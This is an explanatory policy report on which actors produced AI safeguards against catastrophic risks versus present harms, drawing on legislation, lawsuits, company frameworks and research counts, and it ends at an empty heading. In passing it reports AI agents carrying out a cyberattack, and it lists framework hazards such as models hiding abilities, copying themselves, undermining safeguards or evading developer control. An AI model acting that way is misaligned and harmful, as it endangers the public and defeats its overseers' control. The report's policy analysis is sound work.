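# Who produced AI safeguards against catastrophic risks and who produced them against present harms

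## The claimed split and what would count against it

Safeguards against harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, company practices and technical measures meant to make that harm rarer or smaller. People who discuss AI policy usually sort the harms into two groups. The first is possible disasters, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a hugely destructive cyberattack, or acting against its developer's intentions in ways nobody can stop. The second is injuries that people already suffer, such as discrimination in hiring, loss of privacy, fraud, fake intimate images and harm to children who talk to chatbots. A common claim is that protection against disasters came from AI companies' self-written policies and a few recent laws on the most advanced models, while protection against everyday injuries came from lawsuits and regulators with older powers.

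Politicians already argue along these lines. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California asked the state's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill on the most capable models, because it focused on extreme scenarios while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination and fake intimate images, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). These are opinions about who should address which risks. The common claim is about who produced the existing safeguards, so the facts could prove it wrong.

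### 2019 to 2026 in outline

Rules on particular uses of AI came before company promises about the most capable models. In August 2019 Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which required employers to tell job applicants when software would analyse their recorded interviews, and to get their consent. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments of this kind to a government. Companies made more promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force that year.

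American states then began to legislate on the most capable models. *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) dates California's SB 53 to September 29, 2025 and New York's RAISE Act to December 19, 2025. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these cases with the states' earlier claims against the social media company Meta. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out.

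### What the words mean

A *safeguard* is a rule, practice or technical measure that is in force and meant to make a harm from AI less likely or smaller. An example is a filter that blocks a chatbot's answer when a user asks how to grow a dangerous virus.

*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of mass casualties or very large losses from AI, in this report through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. The standard example of catastrophic risk is a model that guides an amateur through making a pathogen. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident.

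*Present harm* is injury that identifiable people already suffer from AI, for example when a screening program rejects an applicant because of her age. The relevant categories are discrimination, privacy loss, fraud, fake intimate imagery and harm to children.

The *producer* of a safeguard is the actor whose decision put it in force. Separate columns list who had the idea and who applied the pressure, because these can be different actors. For SB 53, the idea came largely from industry, since the legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily. Some of the pressure came from a service workers' union and a state oversight commission, which CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists among the bill's supporters. But the legal duty exists because the legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it,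 so they are its producers. A framework that a company wrote before the law remains the company's product.

A drawback of this rule is that a company that adds parental controls because it fears a lawsuit counts as their producer, while the people who made it fear one are listed only as a source of pressure. Anyone who thinks that pressure is the real cause will give the courts more credit than the rule allows. The rule's advantage is that observers can usually find out who made a decision but can seldom prove why.

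### The claim as two statements

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. A frontier statute is a law that places duties on developers of frontier models because of catastrophic risk. An established regulator is a public body whose legal powers are older than the AI systems it applies them to, such as a state attorney general who uses an old consumer protection law against a chatbot company.

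With these, the claim becomes two statements about the years 2019 to 2026:

- **The catastrophic-risk statement.** Developers' own decisions and frontier statutes produced more than half of the safeguards in force against catastrophic risk.
- **The present-harm statement.** Courts and established regulators produced more than half of the safeguards in force against present harm.

The split exists only if both statements are true. If developers produced most safeguards of every kind, the statement about catastrophic risks would be true, but there would be no split.

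### Four stages, from demand to proof

A measure starts as a demand in a bill, a complaint or an open letter. Someone with authority may then adopt it, as when a governor signs the bill or a company announces the policy. It remains only a proposed safeguard until it is in force, meaning that it binds someone or operates in a product. The last stage is evidence that it made the harm rarer or smaller.

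Most demands for AI safeguards do not become law. Legislators in American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about one in nine, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association is a trade group that wants a single national standard, so it has an interest in making state lawmaking look busy. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors could reach, a child protection plan. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

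A court complaint counts the same as a bill. Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, 2026 and asked for court-ordered protections for children. Filing the suit did not change ChatGPT. A judge may refuse the request, grant part of it or never rule on it. If OpenAI changes the product in the meantime, the company produced that change.

Pledges are harder to place because the company that makes the promise is also the one able to keep it. A pledge counts as adopted when a company makes it and as in force when the company acts on it, and the gap between the two can be large. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief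 could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores probably understate companies' security, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public. But without disclosure, outsiders can't confirm that the promised measures exist, and the White House had set up no mechanism to check.

A law can also be adopted but not yet in force. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to an April 2026 summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

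Almost no safeguards have reached the last stage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect companies' practices or actual harm, and that the effectiveness of company frameworks is uncertain. The two statements in the claimed split therefore concern measures in force. Counting these measures gives a useless rule as much credit as a good one, so a high count would not mean that a producer had protected many people.

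### Five ways to change a developer's conduct

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do when it finds them. Most have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens its security, restricts access and monitors use. The level of ability that triggers the response is called a capability threshold. Such policies can affect releases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The company can rewrite the policy unless a law prevents it.

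A *statute* removes some of that freedom. It binds every company that fits its definitions, including those that would never have volunteered, and usually carries penalties. It can create a new duty or, as SB 53 partly does, make an existing industry practice compulsory.

In an *enforcement action*, a public body accuses a company of breaking an existing law. Oregon brought its case under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act and wants at least $2.035 billion as well as the changes to the product. The company may change course because a court orders it to, because the penalty makes the old conduct too expensive, or because it would rather act before the judge does. The court is the producer only of changes made under its order.

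Many such cases end in a *settlement*, an agreement that closes the dispute without a final judgment. Whether a settlement is a safeguard depends on its terms. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026) describes a $125 million settlement with Meta that limits how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, blocks access overnight and stops notifications during school hours. Those are social media rules and do not count towards either statement, but they show how specific a settlement can be. A settlement that only pays money compensates people for an injury and may leave the product unchanged. Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) notes that the chatbot company Character.AI settled, but that alone does not establish a safeguard. Because both sides sign a settlement, we need a convention for naming its producer. We credit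 binding terms on conduct to the court or public body involved, because the company can no longer drop them on its own.

A *private lawsuit* is brought by injured people or their families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. Such suits mainly seek damages, and they put pressure on a company through cost, bad publicity and the internal documents it may have to hand over. A court can also order a company to change its conduct, in which case the court is the producer of the safeguard and the family is the source of the pressure.

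### What would refute the claim

The statement about catastrophic risks would fail if other actors had produced at least half of the safeguards against them. The obvious candidates are regulators using older powers, courts, and governments acting as customers. In its November suit, California demands such a safeguard under the old law of public nuisance, but has not yet obtained it.

The present-harm statement looks easier to refute. It fails if new laws passed by legislatures and developers' own product decisions together account for half or more of the safeguards against present harm, and both groups have been active. The New Republic points out that California already has laws against deceptive AI in elections and non-consensual deepfakes. OpenAI says it now has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company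 knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon replies that teenagers can easily get around the safeguards in the company's version for teens, but that objection is about whether the measures work. If they operate at all, they count as safeguards in force that a developer produced.

Even if a count supports the claim, the result could be an artefact of labelling. Part of the catastrophic-risk statement is true by definition, because any law that regulates frontier models because of catastrophic risk is a frontier statute and so can never count against it. The statement also implies that courts, established regulators and everyone else contributed little, and that part could be false. Sorting research papers raises the same problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) assigns most work on social bias in language models to "AI ethics", and acknowledges that its finding about where research on race ends up is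 therefore "partly true by construction".

Editors' decisions about scope have a similar effect. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A reader who took the report's contents as a list of what "safety" includes would see a wider gap than a year earlier, even though the safeguards had not changed. Classifying each measure by the harm it acts on, rather than by the title of the document, avoids this problem. Of the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs. The White House commitments also included promises on privacy, bias and children. If sorting by harm changed the category of a large share of measures,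 the split would be mostly a difference in labels.

The choice of sources matters just as much. Developers write frontier frameworks about catastrophic risk, so a search confined to them will find little else. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Searching academic papers instead does not solve the problem. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics has long dealt with tangible harms, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate harms from new capabilities. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. The exact figure deserves some caution because a language model did the scoring and the ethics papers all came from two conferences. Still, someone who read only one field's papers would learn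 little about the other field's safeguards.

Court records lean the opposite way, toward present harms. A private plaintiff normally has to show an injury, and public enforcers tend to wait for one even though the law requires less of them. Oregon's attorney general told reporters that no specific incident in his state had prompted the suit, but he based it on incidents elsewhere. Even California's case over rogue agents followed an attack. Nobody can sue over an epidemic that a filter prevented, so the absence of judgments about AI and biological weapons is weak evidence that courts would refuse to act on them. A fair test has to search company product rules for measures against present harm, and court and regulatory files for measures against catastrophe, because those are the measures each source is least likely to contain. If both searches found many, the split would be due more to where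 people had looked than to who produced the safeguards.

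## Counts of laws, company documents and court opinions

Several research teams have counted how often federal documents, court opinions and company reports deal with each kind of harm from AI. These counts are a useful check on the claimed split because they cover hundreds of texts, too many for a few famous lawsuits or bills to determine the result. But a bill that died in committee can count as much as a law in force, and a court opinion counts even if the judge dismissed the case.

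### Federal documents on AI

The broadest count, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), analysed 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents include laws, bills, regulations, executive orders and agency papers. They come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

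A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document never mentions the risk. A score of 2 means minimal coverage, with a few sentences at most and no specific remedy. A score of 3, or "good coverage", requires a clear description of measures against the risk, typically at least a paragraph long. The document has to address the risk itself. For example, a plan for an agency's AI committee gets no credit under "governance failure" unless it discusses how such arrangements could fail. Before the full run, the project had compared several models with expert reviewers on only six documents, so the individual scores are somewhat uncertain.

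If new AI policy dealt mainly with disasters and left everyday injuries to older law, federal documents written specifically about AI should cover disasters much more than everyday injuries. The table gives figures for three catastrophic risks, then three present harms.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
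| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Privacy loss | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |

The documents have more mentions of present harms than of catastrophic risks, 431 against 273, although a document that mentions two risks counts twice. Of the six risks, privacy has the most mentions and fraud has the most documents with good coverage. The level of detail is nearly the same for both groups, with good coverage in 36% of the mentions of catastrophic risks and 34% of the mentions of present harms. Including more categories would widen the gap in mentions, since 84 documents mention AI systems that work less well for some groups of people and 38 mention toxic content, which includes child sexual abuse material.

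The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories, probably through a layout mistake. If the counts were swapped too, present harms would still have more mentions, by 383 to 321.

There are also large differences within each group. Federal authors covered some catastrophic risks much more than others. Only 38 documents, under 6% of the set, mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, the category closest to loss of control, and ten of those have good coverage. Almost five times as many documents have good coverage of weapons and cyberattacks.

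Some categories don't belong clearly to either side. The most common risk, covered in 332 documents, is that attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Someone who breaks into a hospital's AI system might steal patients' records, which is a present harm, while someone who breaks into a power company's might cause a disaster. The same security measure could help against both. The weapons category also ranges widely, from cheaper malware to autonomous weapons and biological agents. Since 415 of the 684 documents mention national security, some of the 112 on weapons and cyberattacks may concern the military's own use of AI rather than any duty on developers.

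### What the federal count leaves out

Hung and colleagues describe their results as a measure of attention, mainly because the set mixes proposals with enacted rules. The published totals don't separate the two, so a reader can't tell how many of the 62 documents with good coverage of fraud are binding.

The count also gives every document the same weight, and AGORA sometimes lists one section of a law as a separate document. Among the 684 documents, a major executive order on AI counts as much as the section of a flood-forecasting act that deals with a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research priority.

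A more serious gap for the present-harm statement is that AGORA typically excludes general laws that apply to AI without being about it. Courts and established regulators work mainly with such laws. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has used its ordinary power against deceptive business practices to sue a company over false claims about its AI. Experts rate finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the AI documents that mention fraud also mention finance. Hung and colleagues point out that older rules, which are not in the archive, already regulate the sector heavily, so the 20% figure is not good evidence that the government has neglected AI fraud at banks.

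The catastrophic-risk statement has its own gap, because a federal set excludes all state laws on AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies.

Each omission excludes safeguards on a different side of the split, and nobody has measured which excludes more, so the federal figures can't show who produced most safeguards of either kind. They are still good evidence that Washington's AI documents aren't mostly about disasters.

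### What federal judges wrote about

Court opinions are the natural place to look for safeguards against present harm. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched a federal archive for opinions that used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in their first ten pages. The search, last run on April 25, 2026, returned 727 opinions. They kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute, which date from 2006 onwards. GPT-5 sorted most of these by topic, and human reviewers checked a sample of 50.

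The largest group, 217 opinions, was about AI as a tool of litigation, for instance when someone filed court papers that a chatbot had written. Another 135 concerned intellectual property, such as patents or the use of copyrighted books to train a model. Consumer protection accounted for 86, data protection for 43, harmful conduct for 38, discrimination and civil rights for 22, and competition for 18. The paper's percentages are based on 559 opinions in the text but 469 in the main table. The table's share for the litigation group works out to 127 opinions instead of 217. The other six counts are the same in both and add up to 342.

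Of those 342 opinions, 189 (55%) are in the four groups closest to present harm. That figure overstates the share about present harm, because the consumer protection group includes suits by investors who said a company had exaggerated its AI products, such as a pension fund's case against Oracle. Any money those investors lost was lost because of claims about AI, not because of anything an AI system did. The harmful-conduct group includes a firm's complaint that a customer had used its AI service without paying. Other cases fit better, such as the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's suit over robocalls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice.

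Excluding the opinions about AI in litigation, governments were plaintiffs in only 21 of these cases, while individuals were plaintiffs in 150. Some of the individuals' cases were about intellectual property rather than present harms. Still, if federal courts produced many safeguards, most of the pressure probably came from private individuals rather than regulators.

Yu and Hutson started from a list of AI policy problems by the legal scholar Ryan Calo and found no litigation under "safety and certification", the only category that looks relevant to catastrophic risk. This fits the claim that courts contributed little against such risk, but it is a weak test. Certification is a much narrower subject than catastrophic risk, and courts aren't equipped to create a general scheme for certifying AI systems. A suit over a cyberattack by an AI agent would more likely appear under harmful conduct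 or data protection. The search also ended more than six months before California sued OpenAI over such an attack.

A court opinion may not protect anyone. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court considered claims that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had promoted content linked to terrorist attacks. It held that Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, barred the claims. The court never decided whether the algorithm had caused harm, and Facebook did not have to change it. Yu and Hutson found that obstacles like this come up repeatedly, especially in cases about recommendation systems. Defendants also argue that the plaintiff has no concrete injury or agreed to private arbitration.

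Perhaps for this reason, the opinions are a poor guide even to which present harms are common. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, 147 incidents (about 15%) involve discrimination or unequal performance across groups. Discrimination accounts for 22 of the 342 opinions (6%).

All these figures could also be too low. The search covered only federal courts, so it missed cases that state attorneys general brought in state court. Cases often settle before a judge writes anything about their merits. The search might also have missed opinions that used "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of "artificial intelligence". If courts and regulators did produce most safeguards against present harm, much of the evidence would be in state court files and settlement agreements.

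### What large companies acknowledge

Documents from publicly traded developers of general-purpose AI suggest that another version of the split is wrong about them, namely that such companies concentrate on disasters and leave everyday injuries to others.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the 100 largest companies in the world by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and recorded which of the same 24 risks each company acknowledged. They counted any public statement that recognizes a risk as real or relevant as an acknowledgement, even if the company didn't say it was doing anything about the risk.

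Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the thirteen (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against its designers' or users' goals. The group is small, but a few coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The pattern was similar across the whole top 100, where 41 companies acknowledged discrimination, 29 fraud and 26 privacy loss, while four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and two misalignment. The exception was weapons and cyberattacks, which 35 companies acknowledged. But this category includes a bank that warns investors about AI-written malware, even if its concern is ordinary theft from its customers, so not all 35 companies were necessarily discussing mass casualties.

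The sample omits OpenAI and Anthropic because the researchers chose companies by stock-market value and neither was listed. The study also excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe individual models and often report tests for dangerous abilities. Annual reports made up 41% of the documents. Companies write these for investors and have a legal reason to list anything that could lead to a costly lawsuit, which makes them more likely to mention discrimination than misalignment. A study of frontier safety frameworks and model cards would probably find much more about catastrophic risk. The result is therefore evidence of what large listed companies say to the public and their shareholders, but much weaker evidence of what the leading AI developers do.

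The researchers also looked at the 100 largest companies, 71 of which reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk. They planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, which would have come close to a count of safeguards by hazard. They couldn't do this because companies rarely gave enough detail. A company might report "human oversight" of its AI, for example, without saying whether the purpose was to catch biased decisions or to stop a dangerous action. For the largest companies, then, the public record often doesn't show whether a measure addresses catastrophic risks or present harms.

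### Who experts think should act

The same group of researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who *ought* to deal with each risk (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey took place between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for each risk, based on whether the actor should lead on the problem, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm.

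For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped as one category, got similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI got a 2 or 3. The experts mostly held both developers and the government category responsible for catastrophic risks as well as present harms.

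The survey of experts gives little support to the idea that the split in production is a sensible division of labour, with regulators best suited to deal with discrimination and developers best suited to deal with bioweapons. It doesn't rule the idea out, because it combined the three parts of responsibility into one score. A developer could get a 5 for discrimination because its model causes the problem, even if an employment regulator is better placed to fix it.

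The survey has other limits. It had no separate category for courts, so it can't show whether experts wanted judges to take the lead on present harms. Nearly four in five participants came from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

The company study compared these ratings with company documents and found no apparent relationship between how responsible experts held companies for a risk and whether companies acknowledged it. An actor's responsibility for a harm is therefore a poor guide to whether it will mention that harm, let alone produce a safeguard, which is much harder.

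### From attention to production

Low counts are more informative than high ones. An institution that hardly mentions a risk probably hasn't produced many safeguards designed for it. Only ten federal documents in AGORA describe detailed measures against AI systems pursuing their own goals. Unless the scoring is badly wrong, AI-specific federal rules can't have been a major source of protection against loss of control by January 2026. The 62 documents on fraud don't show that such rules were a major source of protection against fraud, since most of them could be failed bills.

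Even a perfect count of documents would depend on what counts as one item. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that collects their facial measurements or fingerprints without consent. The act appears once in a count of laws but repeatedly in the court study, in cases against the dating app Bumble, a trucking company and others. The Illinois legislature created the duty to get consent, so a count of opinions would overstate the courts' role, especially since a ruling that only lets a case continue doesn't order anyone to do anything.

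The counts understate frontier safety frameworks. One framework can contain rules on testing, security, access and monitoring but would count as only one document. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks would not count at all, because they fall outside the federal archive, the court opinions and the company sample. The catastrophic-risk statement depends heavily on those two companies' decisions, so these counts provide little evidence for or against it.

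## Developers' frontier safety frameworks and the statutes built on them

The counts above left out the leading developers' frontier safety frameworks and the state laws that now require them, the documents that matter most to the catastrophic-risk statement. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, so it is describing a practice it helped create.

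### How a framework works

The twelve frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same steps. The company names a hazard, such as biological weapons, and then describes how capable a model would have to be to make that hazard much worse. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's chatbots instead of a fixed 2021 baseline, each might add only a little help, and successive models could reach a dangerous level without any one of them crossing the threshold.

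Next, the company tests the model. A model may have a dangerous ability but not show it in the test, perhaps because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. In seven of the twelve frameworks, companies therefore promise tests that try to bring out everything the model can do. If the results come close to the threshold, the company makes the model's weights harder to steal and tightens limits on what users can get the model to do. Eleven frameworks cover the security of the weights, and all twelve cover limits on use.

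The company then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the next level, "Critical". Nine of the twelve frameworks give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Finally, the company publishes the framework, and often reports each model's results in its model card.

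OpenAI followed several of these steps with a model called Astra. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Although the assessment was still preliminary, the company said it had already paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

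OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's employees, and another before outsiders get access. OpenAI makes these decisions itself. An internal advisory group may review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation whose model is under review.

### Hazards inside and outside the frameworks

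The table shows which hazards three leading developers' frameworks cover, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. "Yes" means the framework covers the hazard, though it may not set a threshold for it. "Research" means OpenAI studies the hazard but has not yet made it a category with binding thresholds. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework shown here.

| Hazard | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
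|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that work against their developer's aims | No separate category | Research | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |
| Discrimination, privacy loss, fake intimate imagery, harm to children | No | No | No |

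OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the criteria the company uses to choose which hazards to cover. A hazard must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Most present harms would probably fail at least one of these tests, even when many people suffer them. Biased hiring, for example, can ruin someone's career, but employers discriminated long before they had software, and a court can award compensation.

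A company that leaves a hazard out of its framework may still address it by other means. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it said it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

The frameworks also cover catastrophic risks unevenly. All three cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only Google DeepMind's has thresholds for misalignment, the hazard closest to loss of control. OpenAI's research list includes models that hide their abilities, copy themselves to other computers or undermine safeguards, but finding one of these abilities in a test would not automatically require a safeguard under the framework's two-level system. The frameworks are therefore much better evidence for the catastrophic-risk statement in biology and cybersecurity than in loss of control.

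### From company policy to state law

The first company framework appeared in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one as promised.

California's legislature tried to impose stricter duties with SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He signed the milder SB 53 a year later, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Amendments had made SB 53 milder before he signed it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes that replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", limited the framework requirement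 to large developers and narrowed the incidents companies had to report.

New York's law moved in the same direction after the governor signed it. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 reduced those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. It also matched California's approach by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

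Developers acted about two years before legislators did. The laws' wording is stronger evidence than this timing that legislators built on company practice, because they could have acted later without drawing on it. New York's act repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. Both legislatures said they acted because some developers did not provide enough consistent information.

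### How much the frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is responsible. The researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 grades, so others can check the judgments.

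The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. An imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. A typical company could therefore triple its score by making promises its competitors already make, but would still fall far short of the standard.

The easiest gains are in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company combining the best practices of all twelve would score 75%. Companies could borrow familiar arrangements from other industries, such as internal audits, but seven of the twelve scored zero on those. Risk analysis would be harder to improve by copying one another, since a company combining all twelve's best practices would score only 39%.

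These scores depend on the choice of standard, which came from a proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the graders. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural for a young field that, unlike aviation, has not had decades of accidents to learn from. The graders also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it, so a company with excellent security and a vague document would score badly.

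Most of the frameworks describe important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Saying that a company may consider a pause does not commit it to one, so such a statement is not a safeguard in force. On loss of control, the frameworks mostly describe research the companies hope to do rather than measures they will apply. Counting every paragraph of a framework as a safeguard would therefore exaggerate how much developers have produced.

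Some of the problems could grow as companies revise their frameworks. Several companies measure the risk from their own model against what competitors' models already allow, so one company's lower standard could give the others a reason to lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They graded the 2025 versions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

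### What the three laws require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of the same template. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

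The laws also share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Its threshold for casualties or property damage applies only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

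This definition is narrower on cyberattacks than most frameworks, which also cover models that help human attackers. It would seem to exclude a billion-dollar attack in which a criminal closely directed the model, because a human was supervising. But it includes theft by false pretences, so it could treat fraud, a present harm, as a catastrophic risk if an AI system committed it on its own and on an enormous scale.

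A company's central duty is to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security for model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. New York requires the description to be "in detail". But each company chooses its own thresholds, and none of the three laws prohibits releasing a model that crosses one.

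The table compares other provisions, using AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
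| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
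| Disclosure of ownership and a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, so a person injured by a model could not sue under these laws. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue threshold for a "large" developer, although a company could commit several.

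Of the three laws, only SB 53 is in force by the end of 2026, so the other two can't count as safeguards produced between 2019 and 2026.

### Existing practice and new duties

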